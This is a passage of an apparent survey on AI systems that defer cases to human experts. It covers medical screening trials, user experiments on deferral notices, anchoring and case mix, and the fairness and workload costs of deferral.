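Hospital records can avoid the majority-vote problem because a biopsy or a later diagnosis often shows who was right. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) used such records in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* to test CoDoC, a system that decides when an existing diagnostic model should defer to a clinician. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the model's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis, not the scan itself. It learns the ranges of scores in which clinicians were more reliable than the model, and defers new cases whose scores fall in those ranges.

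On British breast-screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual process, in which two readers examine each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. It also reduced clinicians' workload by 66% without missing more cancers. In tuberculosis screening tests, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial models, without missing more cases, so the benefit depends on the model a hospital already has.

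These figures depend on clinicians making the same decisions after the system removes most of their cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 screened women have cancer, and a system handles two-thirds of the scans itself, including 10 with cancer. Among the scans left for clinicians, the cancer rate rises from 1% to 2.7%. Clinicians may recall more women if they notice the change, and may become worse at recognizing normal scans because they see fewer of them.

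Language models let a system hand over an explanation along with the case. Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a guided deferral system that classifies disease from medical reports. When it is uncertain, it defers to a clinician and supplies guidance on the case. Their pilot study with people offers early evidence that the guidance can help, but it is too small to establish how this would work in a hospital. Guidance also brings back the risk of over-reliance, which deferring without guidance avoids. Models can also pass information to each other along with a case. In *Evaluating fine-tuned, embedding-based, and zero-shot models for aspect-based sentiment analysis*, a language model receives each case with a smaller model's prediction, and can keep the label, revise it or abstain.

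### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence from routine work comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues published its final results in January 2026. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists in this group saw the risk scores and the system's marks on suspicious areas.

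Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. The remaining cancers were *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial met its main aim, which was to rule out a substantial increase in interval cancers. Interim results had shown that using AI reduced readings by 44%.

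The interval-cancer result matters because the detection rate can rise without any benefit to patients. Suppose screening finds 300 cancers and another 100, the interval cancers, appear before the next round. The detection rate is 75%. If a new method also finds 50 tumours that would never have caused symptoms, the rate rises to 350 out of 450, or 78%, but there are still 100 interval cancers. A clear fall in interval cancers would have been stronger evidence that the extra detections were useful.

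The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from routing, because the AI group differed from the comparison group in two ways. The risk score determined how many radiologists read each scan, and the radiologists had the AI's advice. The advice may have improved each reading enough to more than make up for the missing second reader. Or the radiologists may have read the riskiest scans more carefully because they knew the scores. Separating these effects would take at least two more groups. In one, the score would determine the number of readers, but the readers wouldn't see it. In the other, two radiologists would read every scan with the AI's help.

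A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so coverage, the share of cases the AI decides alone, was zero. The risk score also did not account for the accuracy of the available radiologists. The trial supports using a model to direct human attention in a large screening programme, but it gives only indirect support to systems in which the classifier makes the final decision on most cases.

### Agents that ask for help

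AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, hand decisions back to people in everyday use. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These data come from real work, but they measure how often the agent asked, not whether asking helped. An agent may ask about a choice it would have got right, or make a wrong choice without asking. Measuring whether asking helped would require a sample of tasks in which the agent records what it would have done without an answer, and someone later judges both that choice and the person's.

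## Do people judge deferred cases as well as the system expects?

Learning to defer assumes that an analyst's past accuracy carries over to deferred cases. This assumption fails only if deferral changes how an analyst judges a given case. Low accuracy on deferred cases isn't enough to show that it does, because those cases are often hard.

Let $q(x)$ be the analyst's chance of being right on case $x$ under the old conditions, and $q_d(x)$ the chance once the system has deferred it. The system's accuracy then differs from the forecast by

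$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,\big(q_d(x)-q(x)\big)\big].$$

In the earlier example of 100 deferred purchases, the model would get 60 right and the analyst 85. If the 85 is a forecast from past records and the analyst gets only 75 right, deferring adds 15 correct decisions instead of 25. If the analyst gets fewer than 60 right, deferring leads to fewer correct decisions than using the model alone.

Experiments have tested whether people judge cases differently when they are told that the model deferred, see the model's own prediction, or face an unusual mix of cases.

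### Telling people that the model deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied the notice and the prediction together in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. Their images came from motion-triggered camera traps in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether a picture contained an animal, and about seven in ten did not. The system deferred pictures whose model scores fell in a range where people were more reliable than the model. It deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test pictures. The model was right on 57.7% of those and 97.8% of the rest.

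Each of 198 online participants judged 80 deferred pictures, 20 under each of four conditions: with a notice that the model had deferred, with the model's prediction, with both, or with neither. They didn't know that the model had deferred every picture. The researchers chose pictures so that the model was right on exactly half. The table shows the participants' accuracy, with the lower row calculated from the published averages.

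| | No notice | Notice of deferral |
|---|---|---|
| **No prediction** | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| **Prediction shown** | About 56% | About 59% |

On average, telling people that the system had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.0 percentage points, and showing them its prediction lowered it by 2.4. Both effects were statistically significant, so the best message announced the deferral and withheld the prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice made people expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder, but they did not check this by analysing how long people took.

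There is better evidence on why the prediction hurt. It suggests *anchoring*, the tendency to move one's judgment towards an answer one has already seen. When people could see the prediction, their agreement with the model rose by 8 percentage points on average, with a rise of 11.6 points when they were unsure of their answer and 4.5 points when they were confident.

Anchoring on the model's predictions hurt accuracy more than it helped, even though the model was right half the time, because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same pictures. Without seeing the prediction, participants agreed with the model on 69.6% of the pictures it got right but only 44.9% of those it got wrong, so the prediction could mislead more people than it could correct. Shown without a notice, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points where the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where the model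 was wrong.

If these two figures stayed the same at other levels of model accuracy, showing the prediction would start to help once the model was right on more than 63% of the deferred pictures, because $5.1\times0.63\approx8.7\times0.37$. The model was right on 57.7% of all the pictures it deferred. At that level, showing the prediction would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 points in the balanced sample, so the experiment probably exaggerates the harm of showing the prediction in actual use.

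Other experiments have found that people give a model's predictions too little weight rather than too much. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found this in an online fact-checking experiment, mainly because participants were overconfident in their own judgment. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident, and otherwise deferred to people and showed them its prediction, though showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of deferring. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists also underweight AI predictions. Anchoring may be strongest in people who are unsure of themselves, as many of the Serengeti participants must have been. Two experts who worked with the Serengeti data took the same survey, and the notice improved both their scores,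 but two people are too few to draw a conclusion about experts.

### Deferred images compared with random ones

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) found in *Human-AI Collaboration* that telling people about the deferral had no clear effect. Participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as bears and boats. The system had learned from other people's recorded answers, and it deferred a photograph when its estimate of a person's chance of being right exceeded the classifier's confidence.

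The researchers randomly divided 196 online participants into three groups, and each participant labelled 20 photographs. Two groups received deferred photographs, but only one knew they had been deferred. The third received a random selection from the whole test set. Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction with the task and their self-efficacy (belief in their own ability to do the task).

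| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1–5) | Self-efficacy (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred photographs, told | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Deferred photographs, not told | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random photographs | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The classifier alone was right on 75.8% of the test set but on only 60% of the deferred photographs. Together, the system and the informed group were right on 80.0%, better than either alone. These figures imply that the system deferred about 17% of the photographs. The result supports one part of the assumption, since some people's recorded answers predicted which photographs other people would judge well.

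Hemmer and colleagues conclude that deferral improves people's performance. But the groups that differed by 17 points judged different photographs, so the gap mostly shows that the system picked ones people find easy. Only the comparison between the two groups with deferred photographs tests the effect of the notice, and those groups differed by 0.8 points. With about 65 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to +5 points, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the 3.5 points that the notice alone added in the Serengeti study.

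Hemmer and colleagues also conclude that higher self-efficacy explains part of the gain in accuracy. However, participants rated their self-efficacy after labelling the photographs, so easier photographs could have made them both more accurate and more confident, without confidence affecting accuracy. The finding on satisfaction is easier to accept, but it may apply only when the deferred cases suit people. Someone who spends the day on pictures like those from the Serengeti, where accuracy was close to chance, might enjoy the work less.

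### Clinicians who know that a model abstained

Those two experiments tested few or no trained experts. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), and a patient can have more than one. Each cause has its own standard treatment, so every patient requires three decisions.

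Each clinician read nine patient descriptions based on real cases. The first three came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to two groups. One group saw the model's predictions for all three causes. For the other group, the system hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that, when the model deferred, it might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition.

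The table covers only decisions where the system would hide the prediction, about 89% of which were wrong predictions.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A notice of deferral | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the rise in unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they had without AI. This 11-point rise was statistically significant, but the seven-point difference in overall accuracy between the notice and no AI was not. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the rise in missed treatments, which could matter a great deal because undertreating these patients may be more harmful than overtreating them.

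Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the confirmation step. Or the predictions still shown may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. The second explanation wouldn't apply to a system that defers a whole case without showing any predictions.

The order of the cases may also explain the rise in missed treatments. Everyone judged the cases without AI first, and missed treatments then rose by about the same amount in both groups, so clinicians might simply have prescribed less as the survey went on. A third group working without AI throughout would have tested this. Random assignment still supports the comparison between the two AI groups, where the notice led to fewer unneeded treatments than the predictions did.

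### Deferral can fill the queue with one kind of case

Even if people aren't told about the model, deferral changes the mix of cases they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first examined which cases three methods defer. Two are the simple baselines described earlier, one based on the classifier's confidence and the other on a comparison of confidence estimates. The third uses the loss of Mozannar and colleagues.

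Only 3.2% of the chest X-rays used for training showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all the images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. This is reasonable, because a classifier trained on few examples of a condition often has low confidence when classifying it. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, collapsed lungs would make up about 12% to 15% of the deferred set, which is far more than in ordinary work but still a minority.

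The researchers removed training examples of one class from three other datasets to make the deferred set more lopsided. The table shows the percentage of deferred cases that belonged to that class before and after the removal, again with about 10% of all cases deferred.

| Data | Classifier's confidence | Comparison of confidence | Loss of Mozannar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | 53.2 → 91.2 | 45.9 → 67.4 | 51.3 → 89.7 |
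| Hate speech | 47.4 → 91.9 | 50.2 → 89.8 | 47.2 → 92.5 |
| CIFAR-10H | 6.8 → 27.3 | 6.5 → 33.0 | 5.6 → 29.9 |

Nine in ten deferred cases could therefore belong to one class. This is most likely when a class was rare in the training data but is common in use. In fraud review, it could happen if a new kind of scam spread quickly after the team trained the model.

### What a lopsided mix did to accuracy

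Pesenti and colleagues then asked whether such a mix affects people's judgment. Participants decided whether each galaxy was smooth or showed structure, such as spiral arms. The researchers recruited 300 people online and kept the 226 who left the browser tab at most once. Everyone read that a model had deferred 150 images because it seemed safer or better to involve a person. They saw six examples of each class and completed four practice trials, then judged the 150 images without learning whether they were right.

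The researchers randomly assigned each person a mix of smooth and non-smooth galaxies in a ratio of 50-50, 90-10 or 10-90. The images came from the same two pools of 135, so differences between the images can't easily explain differences between the groups. The table shows the share of correct answers. The two approximate figures follow from the others.

| Mix | Smooth galaxies | Non-smooth galaxies | All 150 images |
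|---|---|---|---|
| 50% smooth | 0.72 | About 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 90% smooth | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 10% smooth | 0.79 | About 0.65 | 0.66 |

In both lopsided groups, people did worse on the class they saw most. The mix of classes did not have a statistically significant main effect on accuracy ($p=0.735$), but its interaction with the class of image was significant ($p<0.001$), meaning that the mix changed which galaxies people got wrong.

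The last column shows a fall of about ten points, but the main analysis found no main effect. That analysis gives the two classes equal weight, however rarely a group saw one of them, so the three groups' accuracies are close, at about 0.75, 0.74 and 0.72. In use, most cases belong to the common class, so an employer would notice the ten-point fall. A second analysis by Pesenti and colleagues, which did not separate the classes, found a significant difference between the groups ($p=0.007$).

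### Prevalence effect or test-taker's effect?

Psychologists already knew that the mix of cases affects judgment, but their best-known result goes in the opposite direction from the galaxy study. People tend to miss things that are rare, which is called the *prevalence effect*. For example, an airport screener who almost never sees a weapon becomes more likely to overlook one. The same effect in the galaxy study would have made people do worse on the rare class.

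Signal detection theory helps to explain the difference. It separates a person's ability to tell two classes apart from their threshold for choosing one of them. If smooth galaxies are the target, ability is

$$d'=z(\text{share of smooth galaxies called smooth})-z(\text{share of others called smooth}),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A person who guesses has a $d'$ of 0. The threshold is higher when someone needs more evidence before answering "smooth".

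*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to detect targets did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies tended to report the largest effects.

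The group averages in the galaxy study also point to a change in threshold. $d'$ was about 1.4 with the even mix, 1.4 with mostly smooth galaxies and 1.2 with mostly non-smooth ones. But the threshold moved the other way, towards an even split of answers. People who saw 90% smooth galaxies called 57% of all images smooth. They would have called 67% smooth if they had judged each class as the even-mix group did. People who saw 10% smooth galaxies called about 40% of all images smooth, compared with the 27% expected if they had judged each class as the even-mix group did.

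Pesenti and colleagues therefore favour the *test-taker's effect*. Students who expect the correct answers to vary may doubt themselves after answering "B" several times in a row, and change an answer that was right. The instructions contained equal numbers of examples, which could have encouraged participants to expect an even mix of galaxies.

To look for this effect, the researchers examined when participants switched from one answer to the other. In the two lopsided groups, a switch was less likely to be correct after a longer run of identical answers. Each additional identical answer reduced the odds of a correct switch by about 8% with mostly smooth galaxies and 5% with mostly non-smooth ones. The odds did not fall this way with the even mix. Pesenti and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive because it comes from an exploratory analysis done after the main one.

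The analysis of switches can't distinguish the test-taker's effect from independent judgments, because the same pattern would appear if people ignored their earlier answers completely. In the mostly smooth group, about 98% of "smooth" answers were right, but only 20% of "non-smooth" answers were, because so few of the galaxies were non-smooth. Long runs consist mainly of "smooth" answers, so the switch that ends one is usually to "non-smooth", and usually wrong. If each answer were independent, about 64% of switches would be right after a single answer and 43% after a run of five.

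*Prevalence-induced concept change* is another possible explanation. When one category becomes rare and people get no feedback, they may widen their idea of what belongs in it. For example, people who see fewer and fewer blue dots begin to call some purple dots blue. In the galaxy study, people may have begun to see faint structure in smooth galaxies once structured ones had become rare. A gradual change like this should grow over time. But accuracy did not change significantly between the first, second and third sets of 50 images, so whatever caused the difference seems to have acted early.

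Feedback may determine which of these effects appears. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify abnormal blood cells. The share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20% during each block. When people learned after each cell whether they had been right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, although the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes a large online study of skin lesions that found the same shift with feedback and a slight shift in the opposite direction without it.

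This matters because different jobs provide different amounts of feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise* points out that people who check identities in real security work can't get immediate feedback on every decision, since nobody would need them if the right answer were already known. Fraud analysts get some feedback, but it can be late, as when they learn weeks later that a purchase they approved was fraudulent. None of these experiments shows how such late and partial feedback would affect them.

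Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, which could improve accuracy on the common class. In the mostly smooth group, someone who answered "smooth" every time would have been right on 90% of the images, whereas participants were right on 65%. But the warning could create the usual prevalence effect. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which telling people that abnormal cells were rare made them more reluctant to report one. If the rare class is the dangerous one, a warning could raise overall accuracy but still do harm by making people miss more of the dangerous cases.

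### What a better user study would need

The experiments differ from real deferral in several ways, as the table shows.

| Study | Participants | Deferred cases | Did it test the notice separately? | Cases per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bondi and colleagues | Crowd workers | Chosen so that the model was right on half | Yes | 80 |
| Hemmer and colleagues | Crowd workers | Random sample | Yes | 20 |
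| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinicians | Chosen using the known diagnoses | No | 9 |
| Pesenti and colleagues | Crowd workers | Selected by hand | No, everyone saw it | 150 |

Most participants had little training and nothing at stake beyond a small payment. In the galaxy study, the researchers removed unusual images and those on which fewer than 60% of the original volunteers had agreed. This made the correct answers more reliable, but a real deferral system would send people many such images. The effect of the mix could be larger in a real system, because people have more reason to rely on their expectations when an image is unclear. But it could be smaller for professionals, who have more confidence in their own standards.

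A fraud team could run a more realistic study as follows:

1. **Use trained experts and live routing.** Analysts would work on their usual task while the system decided which purchases to defer. The system would store its prediction of the analyst's accuracy before each answer. Comparing these predictions with the results would directly test whether people judge deferred cases as well as the system expects.
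2. **Mix in ordinary purchases.** If analysts received only deferred purchases, they would know that the model had deferred each one, whatever the screen displayed. Ordinary purchases would also let the researchers vary the mix of cases without changing the deferral rule.
3. **Randomise what analysts learn.** For each purchase, chance would determine whether the analyst saw a notice of deferral, the model's prediction, both or neither. Some analysts should see the same type of message throughout, because people who are used to notices may read something into their absence.
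4. **Record time and confidence.** Longer decision times after a notice would support the idea that it makes people concentrate. Confidence ratings would show whether the model's prediction mainly sways analysts who are unsure.
5. **Count each kind of error separately.** The clinicians' missed treatments show why. Later evidence, such as a customer's report of fraud, should determine who was right wherever possible.
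6. **Continue for several weeks.** Analysts need time to learn what a deferral usually means and to receive their normal feedback. The researchers should hold workloads steady, so that tiredness doesn't look like a reaction to the notice. Measuring any loss of skill would take months.

The study would also need about 1,100 decisions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, assuming the decisions are independent. Detecting effects on a rare kind of purchase would require many more.

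Researchers have already tried parts of this design. For the second round of their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, planned to have 2,000 participants assess eight claims under each of several information conditions, allowing comparisons both within and between people. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, ran a live experiment with 80 people in which a system decided, for each case, whether to show the person a form of support, such as a model's answer, or nothing. The system learned from each result before the next case. The person always made the final decision, so this was not deferral, but a deferral study could use the same kind of live updating.

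The evidence on whether people adapt is only indirect. When clinicians were told that the model had deferred, missed treatments were 13 points higher among those who had never used a decision-support tool at work and 2 points higher among those who had. The second group may have learned from experience not to infer anything from a deferral. But they were also older and more often physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Following the same people from their first deferred case onwards would be a better test.

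## Who bears the costs of deferral?

A deferral system can make an organisation's decisions more accurate on average and still leave some people worse off. Among the people being judged, some groups may gain nothing, and some individuals may wait longer for a decision. The experts may get more unpleasant work, closer monitoring and less practice.

### How a rising average can hide a group's losses

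An early study, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), tested models that abstain when their confidence is low, using five datasets in which a misleading clue often accompanies the right answer. For example, doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom may not have been diagnosed yet.

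As the models abstained more, their average accuracy on the remaining cases rose on every dataset, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often gained less than others or lost accuracy. On a set of sentence pairs, abstaining on half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%. On photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell. The models were confident about many of their errors on these groups, so a confidence threshold did not filter those errors out.

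Suppose a model diagnoses 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B, and hands over the 200 cases on which it is least confident:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, all patients | 810 of 900 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Model right, deferred patients | 100 of 180 (56%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Model right, kept patients | 710 of 720 (99%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |

Accuracy on the kept patients is 94%, up from 87% for all patients, but accuracy for group B has fallen from 60% to 55%. A doctor now decides the other cases, so this drop alone doesn't show that group B is worse off under deferral. If the doctor is right on 90% of the deferred patients in each group, final accuracy is 97% for group A and 62% for group B. If the doctor is right on only 75% of the deferred patients in group B, final accuracy for that group is 59%, below the 60% the model achieves alone.

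### Did deferral help only male patients?

Palomba and colleagues studied a system that defers some chest X-rays to a human. They measured the effect of deferral, which is the human's accuracy on the deferred X-rays minus the model's, separately for male and female patients. For men, the effect was statistically significant at every coverage level above 30% and peaked at about 26 percentage points at 80% coverage. For women, the estimates were positive but smaller, and none was significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that the system benefits male patients but not female patients.

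The evidence doesn't support the second half of that conclusion. The test set contained about 880 X-rays, so at 80% coverage the system deferred only about 175, including both men's and women's. The significance threshold was also very strict, because it was corrected for 665 tests. The result for men implies a standard error of about 4.8 points. If the standard error for women was the same, the effect for women would have had to exceed 19 points to be significant. A gain of 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 21, would not have met that threshold.

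To show that the sexes differ, we need to test the difference directly. If the effect was 26 points for men and 12 for women, the 14-point gap would have a standard error of about 6.8. A gap that size is suggestive but falls well short of the strict threshold.

A group's smaller gain can also be fair. Suppose the model is right for 60% of the deferred men and 80% of the deferred women, and doctors are right for 86% of each group. Deferral raises accuracy by 26 percentage points for the men and 6 for the women, but only because the model was less accurate for the men. An evaluation should therefore report each group's final accuracy as well as its gain.

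### Errors, deferrals and delays

A system can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them unequally, because one group may face more deferrals, or longer waits when its cases are deferred. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of how a deferral can harm the person concerned. A defendant may stay in jail while a court schedules another hearing. A patient may need invasive tests, and someone under continued investigation may face stigma. A delayed loan may hurt a poorer applicant more than a richer one, even if both would certainly repay. Ruggieri and Pugnana add that some people whose cases a model declines to decide may never get a decision.

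Canetti and colleagues used deferral to get around a known impossibility result. When two groups have different rates of reoffending, an imperfect system generally can't equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and the reliability of both kinds of prediction. But it can equalise all of them among the cases it keeps. The method starts with risk scores that are accurate within each group, and defers people until the remaining scores have the same distribution in both groups. If $f_g(s)$ is the share of group $g$ with score $s$, one version defers with probability

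$$1-\frac{\min\{f_A(s),f_B(s)\}}{f_g(s)} .$$

Suppose each group has 100 defendants with the following risks of reoffending:

| Risk | Group A: kept | Group A: deferred | Group B: kept | Group B: deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 80% | 20 | 0 | 20 | 30 |

The kept defendants have the same mix of risks in both groups, so any common threshold gives both the same expected error rates. The deferral rate is also 30% in both. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are much more likely to have to wait. Group A has 59 such people on average, of whom 24 wait, and group B has 41, of whom 6 wait. If waiting means jail, the system delays release for 41% of the people in group A who would not reoffend and 15% of those in group B.

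Deferral rates can also differ widely between groups. On the COMPAS data, with 3,175 African-American and 2,103 white defendants, Canetti and colleagues equalised the error measures between the groups in three ways. The first deferred 67% of the white defendants and none of the African-American ones. The second deferred only African-American defendants, amounting to about 36% of all decisions. The third deferred about a quarter of each group. All three deferred many people with very high or very low scores, about whom the model was confident. The equality holds only for the cases the model decides, since the judge who decides the rest may make more errors on one group.

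The delay a group faces depends on how long reviews take as well as how often its cases are deferred. If a bank defers 10% of one group's applications for ten days and 20% of another's for two, the average delay is 1 day in the first group and 0.4 days in the second. A team should therefore record waiting times by group, including for people who eventually get a favourable decision. More deferrals can also benefit a group if reviews are quick and reviewers make better decisions than the model.

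### Penalties for unequal errors

The fairness penalty of Madras and colleagues adds the gap in error rates between two groups to the training loss:

$$\alpha\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|\mathrm{FPR}_0-\mathrm{FPR}_1\big|+\big|\mathrm{FNR}_0-\mathrm{FNR}_1\big|\Big).$$

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates of the whole system, including the human's decisions. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the weight of fairness against accuracy. If the false positive rates are 20% and 10%, and the false negative rates are 15% and 25%, the penalty is $0.10\alpha$.

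Madras and colleagues tested their deferral system on COMPAS, where the protected attribute was race, and on health insurance records, where it was age. In one test, they trained the simulated expert to treat the groups unequally. The system changed its overall deferral rate and deferred the two groups at different rates to counteract the expert's bias. This reduced the gap in errors partly by creating a gap in deferrals, which is good if deferral does the person no harm but questionable if it means a week's wait. The fairness penalty has no term for delay, although a designer could add one.

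The penalty also falls if results get worse for the better-served group. Raising the lower false positive rate from 10% to 20% in the example would halve the penalty without helping anyone. Deferral can help the worst-served people even without the penalty. When Madras and colleagues set the penalty's weight to zero and used an expert whose reliability varied between groups, the most accurate deferring systems also had the highest accuracy on their worst-served subgroup.

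*Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* offers two fairness objectives for teams whose members have different biases. The first gives each group equal weight in training, regardless of its size. The second, called minimax, minimises the loss of the worst-off group, so harming the better-served group does not improve the objective.

The task was to detect offensive tweets, which were split into those in African-American English (AAE) and all others. In the simulation, 15 of the 20 experts were less accurate on AAE tweets and the other 5 were less accurate on non-AAE tweets. The real test used answers from 170 crowdworkers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

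| System | Simulated: AAE | Simulated: other | Real: AAE | Real: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 96 | 86 | 80 | 76 |
| No fairness objective | 97 | 89 | 83 | 87 |
| Equal weight | 98 | 92 | 81 | 87 |
| Minimax | 97 | 98 | 83 | 87 |

The minimax objective almost closed a ten-point gap with simulated experts, but neither objective made a significant difference with real workers. Deferral raised accuracy by only 3 points on tweets in African American English (AAE) and by 11 on other tweets, so a four-point gap in favour of AAE became a four-point gap against it. These estimates have standard errors of 2 to 5 points, so the reversal could be partly due to chance.

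The result may have been disappointing partly because the workers had few stable biases that a system could learn. Workers who were more accurate on non-AAE tweets were better on them by an average of 8.5 points, and those who were more accurate on AAE tweets by 7.1. But each worker labelled only about 43 tweets of each kind, so chance alone would have produced an average gap of about 7 points even if every worker had been 77% accurate on both.

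Jones and colleagues tried to fix the disparity before any abstention by training models to do well on their worst-performing group, which brought the groups' accuracies close together. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. This approach is also a sensible first step for a deferral team, but it needs group labels during training.

### What if the labels or group data are wrong?

All these remedies compare errors between groups, so they need trustworthy ground truth. Suppose 30 of 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, and a system treats the groups identically, flagging 24 of those 30 and 7 of the other 70. If the police record every offence in the first group but only half in the second, the second group will appear to have 19 false alarms, 12 of which are people the system flagged correctly. The measured false positive rate is then 10% in the first group and 22% in the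 second. A fairness penalty would push the system to close this apparent gap, which would make the true false positive rates unequal.

Selective labels cause a similar problem. In Leitão and colleagues' bail example, a court sees rearrests only among the people it releases. If it refuses bail more often in one group, it therefore knows less about its errors in that group.

Group data can be unreliable too. In the tweet experiments, the groups were based on a model's guess at each tweet's dialect. Many organisations don't record race or other sensitive attributes, or may not be allowed to use them. The two objectives for teams use group membership only in training, but one version of Madras and colleagues' system needs it for every case because it sets separate deferral thresholds for each group.

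These objections are good reasons to audit the labels, but not to stop measuring. An organisation without group data can't tell whether its system has the disparities that Jones and colleagues found. A modest sample with carefully checked outcomes and self-reported group membership would be more useful than a large one with doubtful labels.

### The experts' share of difficult and distressing work

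Deferral also changes the work of the people who receive the cases. Participants in the experiment by Hemmer and colleagues were somewhat more satisfied with deferred photographs than with random ones, perhaps because some cases that are hard for the model are easy for people.

Content moderators face a different problem, because their most difficult cases may include violence or abuse. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by US moderators that the work had harmed their mental health. They attributed the harm to viewing disturbing material, which moderators also do where no model defers cases to them. Deferral can reduce or worsen this exposure, depending on staffing.

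Suppose a platform receives 100,000 reported posts a day, 5,000 of them disturbing. It introduces a model that decides 96,000 posts alone and defers 4,000, including 1,000 disturbing ones:

| Arrangement | Moderators | Posts per person | Disturbing posts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 200 | 500 | 25 |
| Deferral with a small team | 8 | 500 | 125 |
| Deferral with a larger team | 40 | 100 | 25 |

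Deferral cuts the total number of disturbing posts moderators see by 80%. But if the platform keeps the daily quota at 500 posts, each remaining moderator sees five times as many disturbing posts as before. Only the larger team keeps individual exposure unchanged, and even then one post in four is disturbing, up from one in twenty. A limit on disturbing posts per person would protect moderators better than a limit on total posts.

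The training objective can also account for moderators' distress. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* allows the deferral cost to depend on both the case and the expert, so a platform could set a higher cost for sending a moderator a post that is likely to be disturbing. The classifier would then decide more of these posts itself, and its mistakes would affect users.

The best argument that deferral improves work is that it removes routine cases. A fraud analyst who no longer has to approve hundreds of obviously legitimate purchases can spend the time investigating a suspicious one. This is plausible where routine cases are tedious and the organisation gives people more time for each difficult case, but less so where easy cases provided a rest between hard ones or where managers use the time saved to raise quotas. To settle the question, researchers would have to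 compare stress, satisfaction and staff turnover over several months, with the same professionals working with and without deferral. An experiment in which people label photographs for a few minutes can't settle it.

### A record of each person's errors

To choose among several experts, a system has to estimate how often each one is wrong and on which kinds of cases, so it builds a detailed record of each expert's performance. Among the 170 crowdworkers, individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 98%. The published answers use pseudonyms, but an employer would know which worker each record belonged to.

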